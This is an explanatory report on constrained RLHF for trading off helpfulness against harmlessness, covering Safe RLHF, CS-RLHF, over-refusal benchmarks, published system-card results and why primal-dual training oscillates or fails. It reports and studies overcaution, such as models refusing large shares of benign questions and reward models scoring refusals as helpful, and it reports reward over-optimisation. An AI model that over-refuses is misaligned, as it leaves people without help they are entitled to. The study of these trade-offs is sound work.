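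Safe RLHF's average cost of −5.44 is well below the limits of 0 and −3 that Dai and colleagues used. If the rerun had a similar limit, the model was more cautious than its constraint required, and some of its refusals were unnecessary. Liang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimised the harmlessness score.

Safe RLHF's results also varied with the base model. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the fine-tuned starting model's helpfulness score from 0.25 to 0.94 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 5.04. On Mistral-7B, it was the least helpful of the five methods according to both the reward model and GPT-4o. People who ranked four of the methods on about 100 questions also put it last for helpfulness, with a win rate of 31.8%, but second for harmlessness, with 55.0%.

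A reward model can miss over-refusal. When Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors with PPO instead of DPO, the Llama-3.1-8B model's helpfulness score rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and its harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93, but it also refused 69.8% of benign questions, up from 10.1%. The model would therefore have passed a minimum on the helpfulness score despite these refusals. One likely reason is that the reward model can score a well-explained refusal as helpful.

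The other comparison is by Pandit and colleagues, whose method, CS-RLHF, replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier and its adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. Human judges compared answers to 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). CS-RLHF had a win rate of 54% against Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. Against SACPO, it had a win rate of 60% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, though the 52% could easily be chance.

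Absolute rates come from a separate check of 1,000 prompts, in which experts judged whether responses were safe and whether the safe ones were also helpful. The published counts cover only responses that a cost model had already rated safe, so they give a range instead of a single rate. For Safe RLHF, between 71.4% and 92.8% of responses were safe, and at least 66.7% were both safe and helpful. For CS-RLHF, between 84.2% and 94.4% were safe, and at least 78.9% were both. Neither model reached 95% safe responses, even at the top of its range.

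### How researchers test for over-refusal

An over-refusal test consists of benign requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), has 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 similar requests that are harmful, so a model can't pass by answering everything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 benign prompts, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset, and OR-Bench adds 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

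Pandit and colleagues had human judges score two models on XSTest. The percentages here are calculated assuming the benchmark's standard 250 benign and 200 harmful prompts.

| Model | Benign prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 (88.4%) | 179 (89.5%) |
| CS-RLHF | 225 (90.0%) | 191 (95.5%) |

The standard error of each benign rate is about 2 percentage points, so both models fall short of 95% by more than chance would explain. If the thresholds were 90%, CS-RLHF would just pass and Safe RLHF would narrowly fail.

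Safe RLHF refused 11.6% of the benign prompts in XSTest, which are meant to provoke refusals, and 21.2% of the ordinary factual questions in the other comparison. One would expect the higher rate on XSTest, but the two teams trained different models and judged refusals differently. GPT-4o may also have counted some honest admissions of ignorance as refusals.

Safe RLHF's own cost model scored the same XSTest responses very differently, counting only 18 of the benign prompts and 14 of the harmful ones as handled correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost model reacts to keywords. But on the 1,000 prompts it rated just 9.4% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, while Peng and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.58% safe on other prompts. A gap that large suggests that the two teams applied the cost model differently, perhaps with a different cutoff or sign,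 so the human counts are better evidence.

A good XSTest result is also weak evidence that a model resists deliberate attacks. On 120 jailbreak prompts, Safe RLHF gave 22 safe responses and CS-RLHF gave 106. CS-RLHF's own cost model, trained partly on jailbreaks, judged the responses, and this probably favoured CS-RLHF. Even so, CS-RLHF's 88% rate of safe responses was below the 95.5% it reached on XSTest's harmful prompts.

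Neither team used OR-Bench, so their results can't be set beside the 21 open-weight models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

### Anthropic's published results

Frontier developers publish test results in a system card, a document released with a model. Anthropic's cards report how often a model responds harmlessly to requests that break Anthropic's rules and how often it refuses benign requests about sensitive topics.

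On the first measure, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor, Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of the next Opus model's card, reports 99.78% for Opus 4.5. The review also reports that benign refusals rose from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's benign refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so the rate in those categories must have been above average.

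Both error rates are so low that the tests can hardly distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic added harder assessments for Opus 4.6, which refused only 0.04% of harmless requests that came with detailed context. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), argues that the formal tests are no longer good enough to be very informative.

Anthropic's summaries describe the results for newer models in words. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 kept high harmless-response rates and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests but had a slightly lower harmless-response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

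Results for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, show a clearer trade-off. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. In Anthropic's cyber-related tests in Claude Code, its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 by contrast refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more benign ones. Either model could still meet a given pair of thresholds, but these results make it less likely that near-perfect scores on single chat requests carry over to agents.

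Users may also see different behaviour from what these tests measure. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. Separate classifiers can also block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic has temporarily given Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the classifiers' false positives. A developer therefore needs to say whether an over-refusal threshold applies to the model or to the whole service.

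### OpenAI and safe completions

When OpenAI changed its safety training, it also changed what it measures. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues introduced the safe-completion reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. Their stated aim was to maximise helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy. A model can earn the helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by declining with reasons and offering a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues found that this training made the remaining failures less severe. The reward contains no minimum safety rate and no multiplier to enforce one, although the stated aim resembles a constrained problem.

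The approach also makes refusal rates less informative. If a model answers a legitimate chemistry question too vaguely to be useful, a test that counts only refusals would record a success. On harmful requests, the safe-completion rate counts any response that the policy allows, including a flat refusal, so readers also need a separate test of helpfulness on legitimate requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that Astra handles harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. It also reports that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary or judgmental caveats. These comparisons don't establish whether Astra meets a given threshold, since a model that improved from 80% to 90% on both measures would still miss a threshold of 95%.

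OpenAI also built its main safety test from difficult conversations that its existing models did not handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Anthropic's standard tests, by contrast, were too easy. A lower score on OpenAI's test would therefore not show that Astra is less safe than Claude.

Astra's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness also depends on the user. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also applies stricter limits on some topics to users it believes are under 18. An average refusal rate across all users could hide a high rate among flagged users, some of whom may have legitimate purposes.

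### Applying 95% thresholds to all the evidence

For comparison, the table applies the thresholds used earlier for rule-based rewards, which are 95% harmless responses and 95% of benign requests not refused. No developer in the table adopted these thresholds. The rows for Han, Mu and colleagues, and Al Hasan and Biswas use results from earlier sections.

| Model and test | Source | Harmless | Benign, not refused | Meets both |
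|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, XSTest | Pandit and colleagues | 89.5% | 88.4% | No |
| CS-RLHF, XSTest | Pandit and colleagues | 95.5% | 90.0% | No |
| Safe RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B | Liang and colleagues | Not comparable | 78.8% | No |
| Preference vectors, Llama-3.1-8B | Liang and colleagues | Not comparable | 89.9% | No |
| BFPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Liang and colleagues | Not comparable | 93.5% | No |
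| GRPO, no constraints | Han | 91.1% | 98.7% | No |
| GRPO, corrected constraints | Han | 95.2% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Rule-based reward, human judges | Mu and colleagues | 97.3% | 97.0% | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OR-Bench | Al Hasan and Biswas | Over 99% | Over 99% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, standard tests | *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* | 99.78% | 99.77% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, standard tests | Anthropic | Slightly below Opus 5 | Rarely refused | Undetermined |
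| GPT-6 Astra, difficult prompts | OpenAI | Not comparable | Not comparable | Undetermined |

Rows can be compared reliably only within a single source, because prompts and judges differ between sources. The sources also measure harmlessness differently. On XSTest, it is the share of harmful prompts refused, while the figure for rule-based rewards covers responses to all prompts, most of which were benign. Liang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores, which can't be converted into a share of safe responses. Even so, none of their models meets both thresholds, because each one misses the threshold for benign requests.

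### What produced the models that pass

The table is good evidence that some models meet both 95% thresholds, at least for single requests without a determined attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 would meet even 99% thresholds on Anthropic's standard tests. One such model is enough to show that the thresholds are feasible for models of its kind on those tests, but not for a 7-billion-parameter model or on a harder test.

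The evidence that constrained training produces models that meet both thresholds is much weaker. Han's experiment provides the best evidence, since the constrained model meets both thresholds and an otherwise similar unconstrained model does not. But the constrained model clears the harmlessness threshold by only 0.2 points, and Han's 10% ceiling on harm did not require it to reach 95%. Constraints also aren't necessary, because the model trained on rule-based rewards meets both thresholds with an ordinary weighted sum.

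Safe RLHF's failures in the table are equally weak evidence against constrained training, because Safe RLHF constrains only harm. Adding a constraint on over-refusal might improve its results, but neither comparison tested this.

The frontier models differ in too many other ways to credit any one training method with their results. They are far more capable than Alpaca-7B, and in the toy example a better suspicion score was enough to make stricter thresholds feasible.

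The developers also don't say that they use constrained training. OpenAI's published safety methods use a weighted sum, in rule-based rewards, and a product, in safe completions. For Astra, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning for reasoning, changes to the pre-training data and to grading, and training against automated attackers, none of which requires a Lagrange multiplier. Anthropic summarises Opus 5.5's safety test results without attributing them to a constrained objective. Either company could be using multipliers without disclosing it, so it is unclear from the public record whether constrained training contributed to these models.

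## Why can training fail to settle when a satisfactory model exists?

A constrained training run can miss its thresholds even when some policy would meet them all. Updates to the policy and the multipliers depend on each other, so both can oscillate around a solution without reaching it. Runs also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen step size, and all these failures can look alike in the training logs.

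### Circling the solution

Suppose a model refuses a share p of harmful requests, every refusal costs the same amount of helpfulness, and p must be at least 80%. The Lagrangian is (1 − p) + λ(p − 0.8), and the solution is p = 0.8 with λ = 1. Each round updates both numbers with a step size α:

p ← p + α(λ − 1)

λ ← λ + α(0.8 − p)

The table uses α = 0.5 and starts close to the solution.

| Round | Share refused p | Multiplier λ |
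|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 76.3% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 1.08 |
| 6 | 89.1% | 1.03 |
| 8 | 90.3% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 81.2% | 0.85 |
| 12 | 65.7% | 0.87 |
| 14 | 56.7% | 1.05 |

When p first passes 80%, the multiplier is still above 1, so p keeps rising. The multiplier falls while p is above 80%. By the time p comes back down to 80%, the multiplier is well below 1, so p keeps falling below it.

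Li and colleagues show that this happens in any problem of the same bilinear form. Here each round multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), which is 1.118 for α = 0.5. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. The distance grows by a factor of about 4.5 per cycle with α = 0.5 and 1.17 with α = 0.05. If the multiplier update uses the policy's new value of p instead of the old one, the spiral becomes a closed loop, so training still doesn't settle.

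The example has no KL penalty, although Li and colleagues take it as a warning about constrained RLHF in general, including problems that have one. Adding such a penalty can change the result. Suppose the objective also includes a penalty of (κ/2)(p − p_ref)² for moving away from the reference model's refusal rate, where κ is the strength of the penalty. For κ below 2, the updates spiral inwards and settle if the step size α is smaller than κ, and spiral outwards if it is larger. Training a real network is more complicated, because its Lagrangian is not concave in its parameters.

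### Average policies and final policies

In the example, p averages 79.3% over rounds 0 to 13, although it ranges from 59% to 91%. The multiplier λ adds up past shortfalls, so if it stays within bounds, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero over a long run.

Many convergence guarantees cover only this kind of average. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees convergence only for the averages of the policy and multipliers, not for the final ones. Even that guarantee assumes that the optimiser works directly on occupation measures, not on a network's parameters. They cite a result by Ding and colleagues (2020) for a broad class of parameterised policies, in which the average violation shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4) after K updates. At that rate, halving the violation could take 16 times as many updates.

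A developer could deploy the average policy by saving the model after every round and picking one saved copy at random to answer each request. This is expensive, and many of the copies would be unacceptable on their own. In the example, 7 of the 14 copies refuse fewer than 80% of harmful requests.

Averaging the copies' weights into one network takes fewer computing resources, but it does not average their behaviour. In a tiny network whose output is a·b, where a and b are its two weights, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an output of 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Still, Reward Soup merges separately trained models in this way and did reasonably well in the comparison with Safe RLHF, so Pandit and colleagues go too far in concluding that averaging a large model's parameters isn't possible. But the convergence guarantees do not extend to the merged model.

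Developers more often test several checkpoints and keep a good one. In the example, the checkpoints from rounds 4 and 10 exceed the threshold by only one or two points. With several thresholds, though, there may be no checkpoint that meets them all. Suppose the thresholds for helpfulness and harmlessness are both 80%. If half the checkpoints have 95% helpfulness and 60% harmlessness, and the rest have 70% and 100%, then every checkpoint misses one threshold, even though the averages of 82.5% and 80% meet both.

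### Oscillation in language models

Moskovitz and colleagues saw these swings in their GPT-2 experiments, most severely in All-PPO. The METEOR multiplier also oscillated in ξ-PPO, but with long stable stretches. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that averaging results over several runs can hide oscillation, because one run's peaks cancel another's troughs.

One of ξ-PPO's three longer runs became unstable after about twice the usual training time. Its METEOR score fell below the target and its evaluation score dropped. The method had reached these targets in shorter runs, so unreachable targets cannot explain the failure.

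A steady score does not prove that the policy has settled. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with its own single-reward version of ξ-PPO. The constrained reward stayed near its target, but the score from a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, kept changing. Response lengths also varied more erratically than with any other method tested. The paper promotes a rival method and may have tuned this one less, but the result suggests that developers should watch more than the constrained scores.

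### Other reasons for a failed run

The multiplier's step size matters even if the policy responds perfectly. In the toy model with the means 2 apart and a 90% harmlessness threshold, a step size of 10 brings the multiplier smoothly to 1.76. With step sizes between 20 and 40, the multiplier overshoots at first but still settles, while with larger ones it keeps swinging. With a step size of 60, harmlessness goes from 84.1% to 96.0%, then to 82.8% and 96.6%. With a step size of 0.1, harmlessness is still more than 2 points below the threshold after 100 rounds.

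Delay makes large steps riskier. If each update uses the previous round's harmlessness instead of the current round's, the largest step size at which training settles falls from 40 to 20. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, kept multipliers high for too long after the policy met its constraints, so they used very little of it.

Noisy or wrong estimates also move the multiplier. If each batch contains 64 harmful requests, measured harmlessness has a standard error of almost 4 points. With a step size of 10, this noise alone keeps the toy model's true harmlessness varying by about 2 points around its threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues had a related problem early in training, while the network that predicts future rewards was still inaccurate. The multipliers responded to violations that weren't there, or failed to respond to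 real ones, until the researchers switched to the actual rewards.

A policy can also get stuck refusing requests. Suppose it answers benign requests only once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 512 benign requests then has a 95% chance of containing no helpful answer, so there is usually nothing for a higher helpfulness multiplier to reinforce. For a simple choice between answering and refusing, the average policy update is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of answering. The update is about 2,500 times smaller when q is one in 10,000 than when q is one half.

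A strong KL penalty can keep the model from meeting the cost limit, however large the multiplier λ becomes, if the algorithm normalises the reward as Safe RLHF does. As λ grows, the normalised objective approaches −C − β · KL, so the penalty never becomes negligible. Suppose the reference model gives responses with costs of 5 and −5 equally often. With β = 10, the trained model would give the safe response at most 73% of the time, for an average cost of −2.3. To meet a limit of −3, β would have to be at most about 7.2. Safe RLHF used β = 0.1, so this was probably not a problem there.

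The table lists the usual sign of each cause. These signs are inferred from the update rules, not from controlled experiments. A run can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier steps too large | Regular swings above and below the threshold | Use a smaller step size |
| Multiplier steps too small | Lasting violation with a low, slowly rising multiplier | Use a larger step size or starting multiplier |
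| Delayed cost estimates | Swings that shrink when measurements are fresher | Measure the current policy |
| Noisy cost estimates | Irregular variation around the threshold | Use larger batches |
| Policy stuck in refusal | Near-total refusal, however high the helpfulness multiplier | Restart from an earlier checkpoint or add helpful examples |
| KL penalty too tight | Divergence and cost level off while the multiplier rises | Lower β |
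| Too few steps | Scores still improving when the run ends | Train for longer |

### What the size of a multiplier shows

A multiplier can grow large because the policy is slow to respond, so a large multiplier does not prove that a threshold is impossible to meet. Under Dai and colleagues' update for Safe RLHF, with α = 0.04, a starting multiplier of 1 and a constant violation of 1, λ is about 4.4 after 20 updates. Because the steps grow with λ, it reaches about 176 after 27 updates and more than 200,000 after 28. If the policy needed 30 updates to learn to refuse, the multiplier would pass 200,000 before then, even though the threshold was feasible.

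With the same step size and the same violations, an additive update would bring the multiplier λ to only 2.08 after 27 updates, instead of 176. At 176, helpfulness would count for less than 1% of Safe RLHF's mixture, and the policy could easily become overcautious.

The multiplier can fall just as suddenly. If the policy's average cost then fell to 1 below the limit, a single update would cut λ from 176 to about 0.15. If the violation came back, λ would take roughly 140 updates to return to 1. A run could therefore alternate between short periods of extreme caution and long periods with almost no penalty.

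Bounding the multipliers, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, prevents this explosion but makes the warning sign hard to see. The sigmoid function they used for μ-PPO turns a raw multiplier of 5 into a weight of 0.993 and one of 50 into a weight of 1.000. A plot of the weights would hardly distinguish a stable multiplier from one growing without limit, so developers who use such a bound should log the raw values too.

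The bound also slows the multiplier. In the published algorithm, each multiplier's update is proportional to the slope of the bounding function, which flattens towards its ends. At a raw value of 5, the sigmoid's slope is about 38 times smaller than at zero, so the weight falls slowly after the violation ends. The researchers who reimplemented ξ-PPO had this problem with tanh, the function that bounds its weights. Their large batches left few training steps, and multipliers stayed high for too long. They replaced tanh with clipping at −1 and 1, which doesn't slow a multiplier as it leaves the bound. Their runs were still unstable, so slow multipliers cannot have been the only cause.

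### Damping and prediction

One remedy is to let the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as past ones. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) takes this idea from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. The usual multiplier has only the integral term, which adds up past violations. The proportional term adds a penalty for the present violation, and the derivative term adds one when the cost is rising.

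In the two-variable example, a proportional term of strength K has the same damping effect as the penalty κ. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, p rises to at most 82.8% and then approaches 80%. But a stronger proportional term passes more of each batch's noise to the policy. Stooke and colleagues found that their method reduced oscillation and overshoot in simulated robots, but how well it works for language models remains an open question.

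Optimistic updates instead use a prediction of where the other variable is going. A simple version replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the example, with the same step size, p peaks at 83.8% and is 80.3% after 14 rounds, compared with 56.7% for ordinary updates.

*ReLOAD* (2023), by Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, uses optimistic updates to make the last iterate converge in constrained Markov decision processes. In their later work on language models, Moskovitz and colleagues suggested the method as a next step but did not try it.

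Li and colleagues developed an optimistic method for constrained RLHF in February 2026. Each round first predicts a new policy and new multipliers, then uses each prediction to calculate the other's actual update. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if the method can choose any distribution over responses. For a real network, they prove only that it converges to within some distance of the optimum, which depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

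The settings suggested in the proof change the multiplier slowly. With one constraint and scores between −20 and 20, a violation of 1 moves it by only 1/120 per round, and each round needs two policy updates. Larger steps may work in practice, but the example in the theorem doesn't cover them. The proof also assumes strict feasibility, so it offers no guarantee if the thresholds conflict.

### A fixed penalty

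The fixed penalty in CS-RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids multiplier updates altogether. The method maximises:

J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0)

Here J_R is the average reward, J_C is the amount by which average cost exceeds its limit, and λ is fixed. The penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit, so a large λ doesn't reward extra caution the way a weighted sum would.

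In the toy model, any λ above 1.76 gives exactly 90% harmlessness, because the penalty for falling below the threshold would then exceed the helpfulness gained. An ordinary weighted sum with λ = 3.6 would give 95%. If the fixed penalty is too small, the policy settles below the threshold, as with λ = 1.5, which gives 88.5% harmlessness.

Pandit and colleagues state in a theorem that the best policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The reasoning is that the best policy's penalty cannot be greater than the reward it gains by breaking the limit. But if rewards run from −R_max to R_max, as the theorem allows, this gain can be 2R_max, and λ may need to be twice as large as stated. The stated condition is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max.

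Even then, the condition can require a far larger λ than necessary. In the toy model, where R_max is 1, the condition requires λ = 100 to limit the shortfall to one percentage point, although λ = 1.76 is enough to remove it completely. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice and report that this keeps safety high. The theorem also concerns the best policy for the penalised objective, which a training run may not find.

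When measurements are noisy, a large penalty pushes the model past the harmlessness threshold, because it switches on whenever a batch exceeds the limit by chance. With λ = 20 and 64 harmful requests per batch, the toy model would drift to about 93% harmlessness instead of 90%. CS-RLHF outperformed Safe RLHF, but this is weak evidence for the penalty because the two methods also used different cost models.

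If no policy meets the limit, the penalised objective still has a best policy. Its violation exceeds the smallest possible one by at most 2R_max/λ, so a large λ keeps it close to that minimum. In the toy model with 90% thresholds on both behaviours and equal penalties, training would settle at 84.1% on each. The run would look stable, with no rising multiplier, and the remaining shortfall would be the only sign of a problem. A penalty that is too small also leaves a shortfall, but in that case increasing λ reduces it.

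## What would show that the thresholds cannot all be met?

To show that the thresholds cannot all be met, a developer needs an argument that covers every policy in the class, including those that nobody has trained. A failed training run is not enough, because it tries only a few of the possible policies and may miss one that meets every threshold. If the tests are accurate, a single model that passes all of them would show that the thresholds can be met together.

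Training can fail to meet constraints that can be met. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that methods that update multipliers can converge to the right objective value without producing a model that meets the constraints. In their fairness example, a classifier's accuracy settled about halfway through training. After that, the classifier still violated each constraint but one in 30% to 45% of iterations. It met each of these constraints in the other iterations, so each could be met on its own.

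### A proof that covers every policy

A policy's margin on a threshold is vᵢ − θᵢ, its measured level minus the required one. If a policy meets every threshold, all its margins are zero or more, and so is any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights wᵢ. The thresholds are therefore infeasible if, for some choice of weights,

max over all π of Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(π) − θᵢ) < 0

In the toy example with the means 2 apart and both thresholds at 90%, weights of 1 on each behaviour give Φ(t) + Φ(2 − t) − 1.8. The highest value, at t = 1, is 2(0.8413) − 1.8 = −0.117, which is negative, so no cutoff can meet both thresholds.

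One set of weights can be enough to prove that the thresholds cannot all be met, but not every set works. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, the highest weighted sum of margins is +0.030. Because this is positive, it doesn't show whether both thresholds can be met.

If a developer can choose among all probability distributions over responses, weights that prove infeasibility exist for every infeasible set of thresholds, except in borderline cases where the maximum weighted sum of margins is exactly zero. If the developer can choose only from a restricted set of models, such weights may not exist. Model A from the earlier example has 90% helpfulness and 60% harmlessness, model B has 65% and 80%, and model C has 50% and 100%. If the thresholds are 68% and 80%, all three models fall short, but no weights can prove that they do. A fifty-fifty mixture of A and C reaches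 70% and 80%, so its weighted sum of margins is never negative.

### What the multipliers do

Suppose primal-dual training is given both 90% thresholds and no other objective. With a step size of 10 and both multipliers starting at 1, the best cutoff is always t = 1, and each multiplier rises by 0.587 per round. The multipliers reach about 60 after 100 rounds and keep growing. If they start at 4 and 1 instead, they are nearly equal after two rounds and then grow together.

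When no policy can meet both thresholds, the multipliers eventually grow large enough to prove it. Suppose the developer also maximises helpfulness, which lies between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of λ on each threshold, the Lagrangian is at most 1 − 0.117λ. A policy that met both thresholds would have a Lagrangian at least as high as its helpfulness, so its Lagrangian couldn't be negative. At λ = 9 the upper limit is below zero, so no policy meets both thresholds.

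### Infeasibility detection in linear programs

A linear program optimises a linear function under linear constraints. By Farkas' lemma, the constraints are infeasible exactly when some weighted combination of them is a contradiction. The weights are called a certificate of infeasibility, and an algorithm can extract them from its diverging multipliers.

Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, studied a method that alternates between updating the variables and the multipliers. One of their examples requires:

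x₀ + 2x₁ ≤ 2, 3x₀ + x₁ ≤ 2 and x₀ + x₁ ≥ 2

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 5(x₀ + x₁) ≤ 6, so x₀ + x₁ is at most 1.2 and cannot reach 2. When the researchers ran the method on this problem, the variables converged while the multipliers diverged. The variables can stop moving only if the multipliers' growing effects on them cancel out, which here requires the multipliers to grow in the ratio 2 : 1 : 5, matching the weights in the proof.

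Applegate and colleagues prove that this happens for linear programs in general. If the constraints are infeasible, the multipliers diverge in a fixed direction, and that direction is a certificate of infeasibility. Dividing the multipliers by the number of steps k estimates the direction with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The change in the multipliers from one step to the next gives another estimate, which can converge more slowly at first but much faster later. Their algorithm checks these estimates periodically and reports that the problem is infeasible only if one of them satisfies the conditions for a certificate.

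That check takes only a matrix multiplication and a few comparisons for a linear program. For a language model, it would require finding the highest weighted sum of margins that any policy can reach, which is the original training problem with fixed weights.

The theorem also requires the update to be nonexpansive, meaning that two runs from different starting points never move further apart under a suitable measure of distance. A neural network's updates aren't guaranteed to have this property. Its scores are not concave in its parameters, its gradients come from noisy batches, and two random seeds can lead to different policies. The theorem doesn't even cover the earlier two-variable example, where ordinary updates spiralled outwards. A network's rising multipliers can therefore help in choosing which weights to try, but they don't prove that the thresholds cannot all be met.

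The linear theory does apply to a fixed list of responses with known scores, because average scores are linear in the responses' probabilities. In the earlier example of a risky request, a full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, a partial answer scores 1 and 1, and a refusal scores 0 and 2. If the thresholds are 1.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, no mixture of these responses can meet both. With a weight of 4 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, the three responses score 5, 5 and 2, so a mixture scores at most 5, but meeting both thresholds requires at least 5.8.

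If the model could also learn a better partial answer that scored 1.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, it would meet both thresholds by always giving that answer. The certificate was correct only for the three listed responses.

### Why a training run gives no upper limit

Proving that the thresholds cannot all be met requires an upper limit on the best weighted score, but a training run gives only a lower limit. Suppose training on the toy model with the means 3 apart stops early, at 84.1% on both behaviours. With 90% thresholds and equal weights, the summed margin is −0.117, the same as the weaker model's true maximum. But this stronger model could have reached 93.3% on both behaviours, a summed margin of +0.066.

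A comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows how misleading a measured maximum can be:

| Training | Average reward | Average cost | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on reward only | 2.78 | −0.57 | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.05 | −2.97 | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The paper's method | 4.22 | −3.03 | 80.7% | 82.1% |

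Both constrained methods exceeded a reward of 4 while also reducing cost, so a reward threshold of 3 can be met even though the run trained only on reward reached just 2.78. That run may have stopped too early or stayed closer to its reference model.

The dual formula that Huang and colleagues derived comes closest to a true upper limit for language models. It gives the maximum of the Lagrangian over all response distributions, so computing it exactly could prove that a set of thresholds cannot all be met.

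An estimate from samples does not give the same guarantee, because the formula takes the logarithm of an average, and sampling underestimates that on average. Suppose β is 0.1 and every response to a prompt has a combined score of 0, except one that scores 1 and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true value of the dual for that prompt is 0.116, but nearly all samples of 128 responses miss the better one and give an estimate of 0. This error makes the thresholds look harder to meet than they are, so the estimate could wrongly suggest that they cannot all be met.

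### Where a conflict comes from

Some conflicts can be proved without training a model, because they follow from the definitions or the prompts. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the developer measures helpfulness on all the prompts, counting each refusal as unhelpful. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests can be at most 60% helpful, so no model can reach 80% on both measures.

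Two tests can also conflict. If a developer paired the safety labels of Pandit and colleagues, which don't account for the user's intent, with an over-refusal test full of legitimate dual-use questions, the answer needed to pass one test could fail the other.

Even with consistent definitions, the thresholds can be impossible to meet together because users with different intentions can send exactly the same text. Suppose 30% of benign requests are worded identically to 30% of harmful ones, and the model handles all other requests perfectly. If it answers the shared requests with probability p, its helpfulness is 0.7 + 0.3p and its harmlessness is 1 − 0.3p. These add up to 1.7, so the highest level both can reach is 85%, and no model that sees only the text can meet thresholds of 90% on both, whatever its size.

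A model that is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can produce nearly the same numbers. In the toy example where the means are 2 apart, the two distributions of suspicion scores overlap by 31.7%, and helpfulness and harmlessness add up to at most 1.683. But the overlap is in the model's suspicion scores rather than in the requests, so a better model could reduce it.

A limit on KL divergence can create a conflict of its own. Suppose the reference model refuses 1% of harmful requests and the harmlessness threshold requires 90%. On those requests, any policy that meets the threshold has an average divergence of at least:

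0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.82

If the developer caps the divergence on harmful requests at 3, the threshold is infeasible even before helpfulness comes into it.

The scale of a score can make thresholds seem to conflict when they don't, as when errors in Han's scorer made the over-refusal limit impossible to meet. A threshold taken from another scorer may also be higher than any score a good response can get.

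The table gives a test and a remedy for each reason training might miss the thresholds, including a failure of the optimiser when the thresholds don't conflict.

| Source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory definitions | Ask people to write responses that satisfy both definitions | Rewrite the definitions, or measure each behaviour only where it applies |
| Identical requests with different intent | Hide the intent labels and ask people to sort the requests | Give the model more context, or change the behaviour asked for, as safe completions do |
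| Weak discrimination | See whether a larger model or a separate classifier sorts the same text better | Use a more capable model, or train on closely matched pairs |
| Tight KL penalty | Lower β and train again | Keep the lower β, or start from a safer reference model |
| Score scale too low for the threshold | Score ideal responses written by people | Recalibrate the scorer or reset the threshold |
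| Optimiser failure | Try other seeds, step sizes and starting points | Correct the training set-up |

No model can meet all the thresholds if the definitions are contradictory or if a score's known maximum is below its threshold. Failure to sort the requests is weaker evidence. If people can't sort them, the text may still contain clues that a model could use, and if a larger model sorts them no better, an even larger one might.

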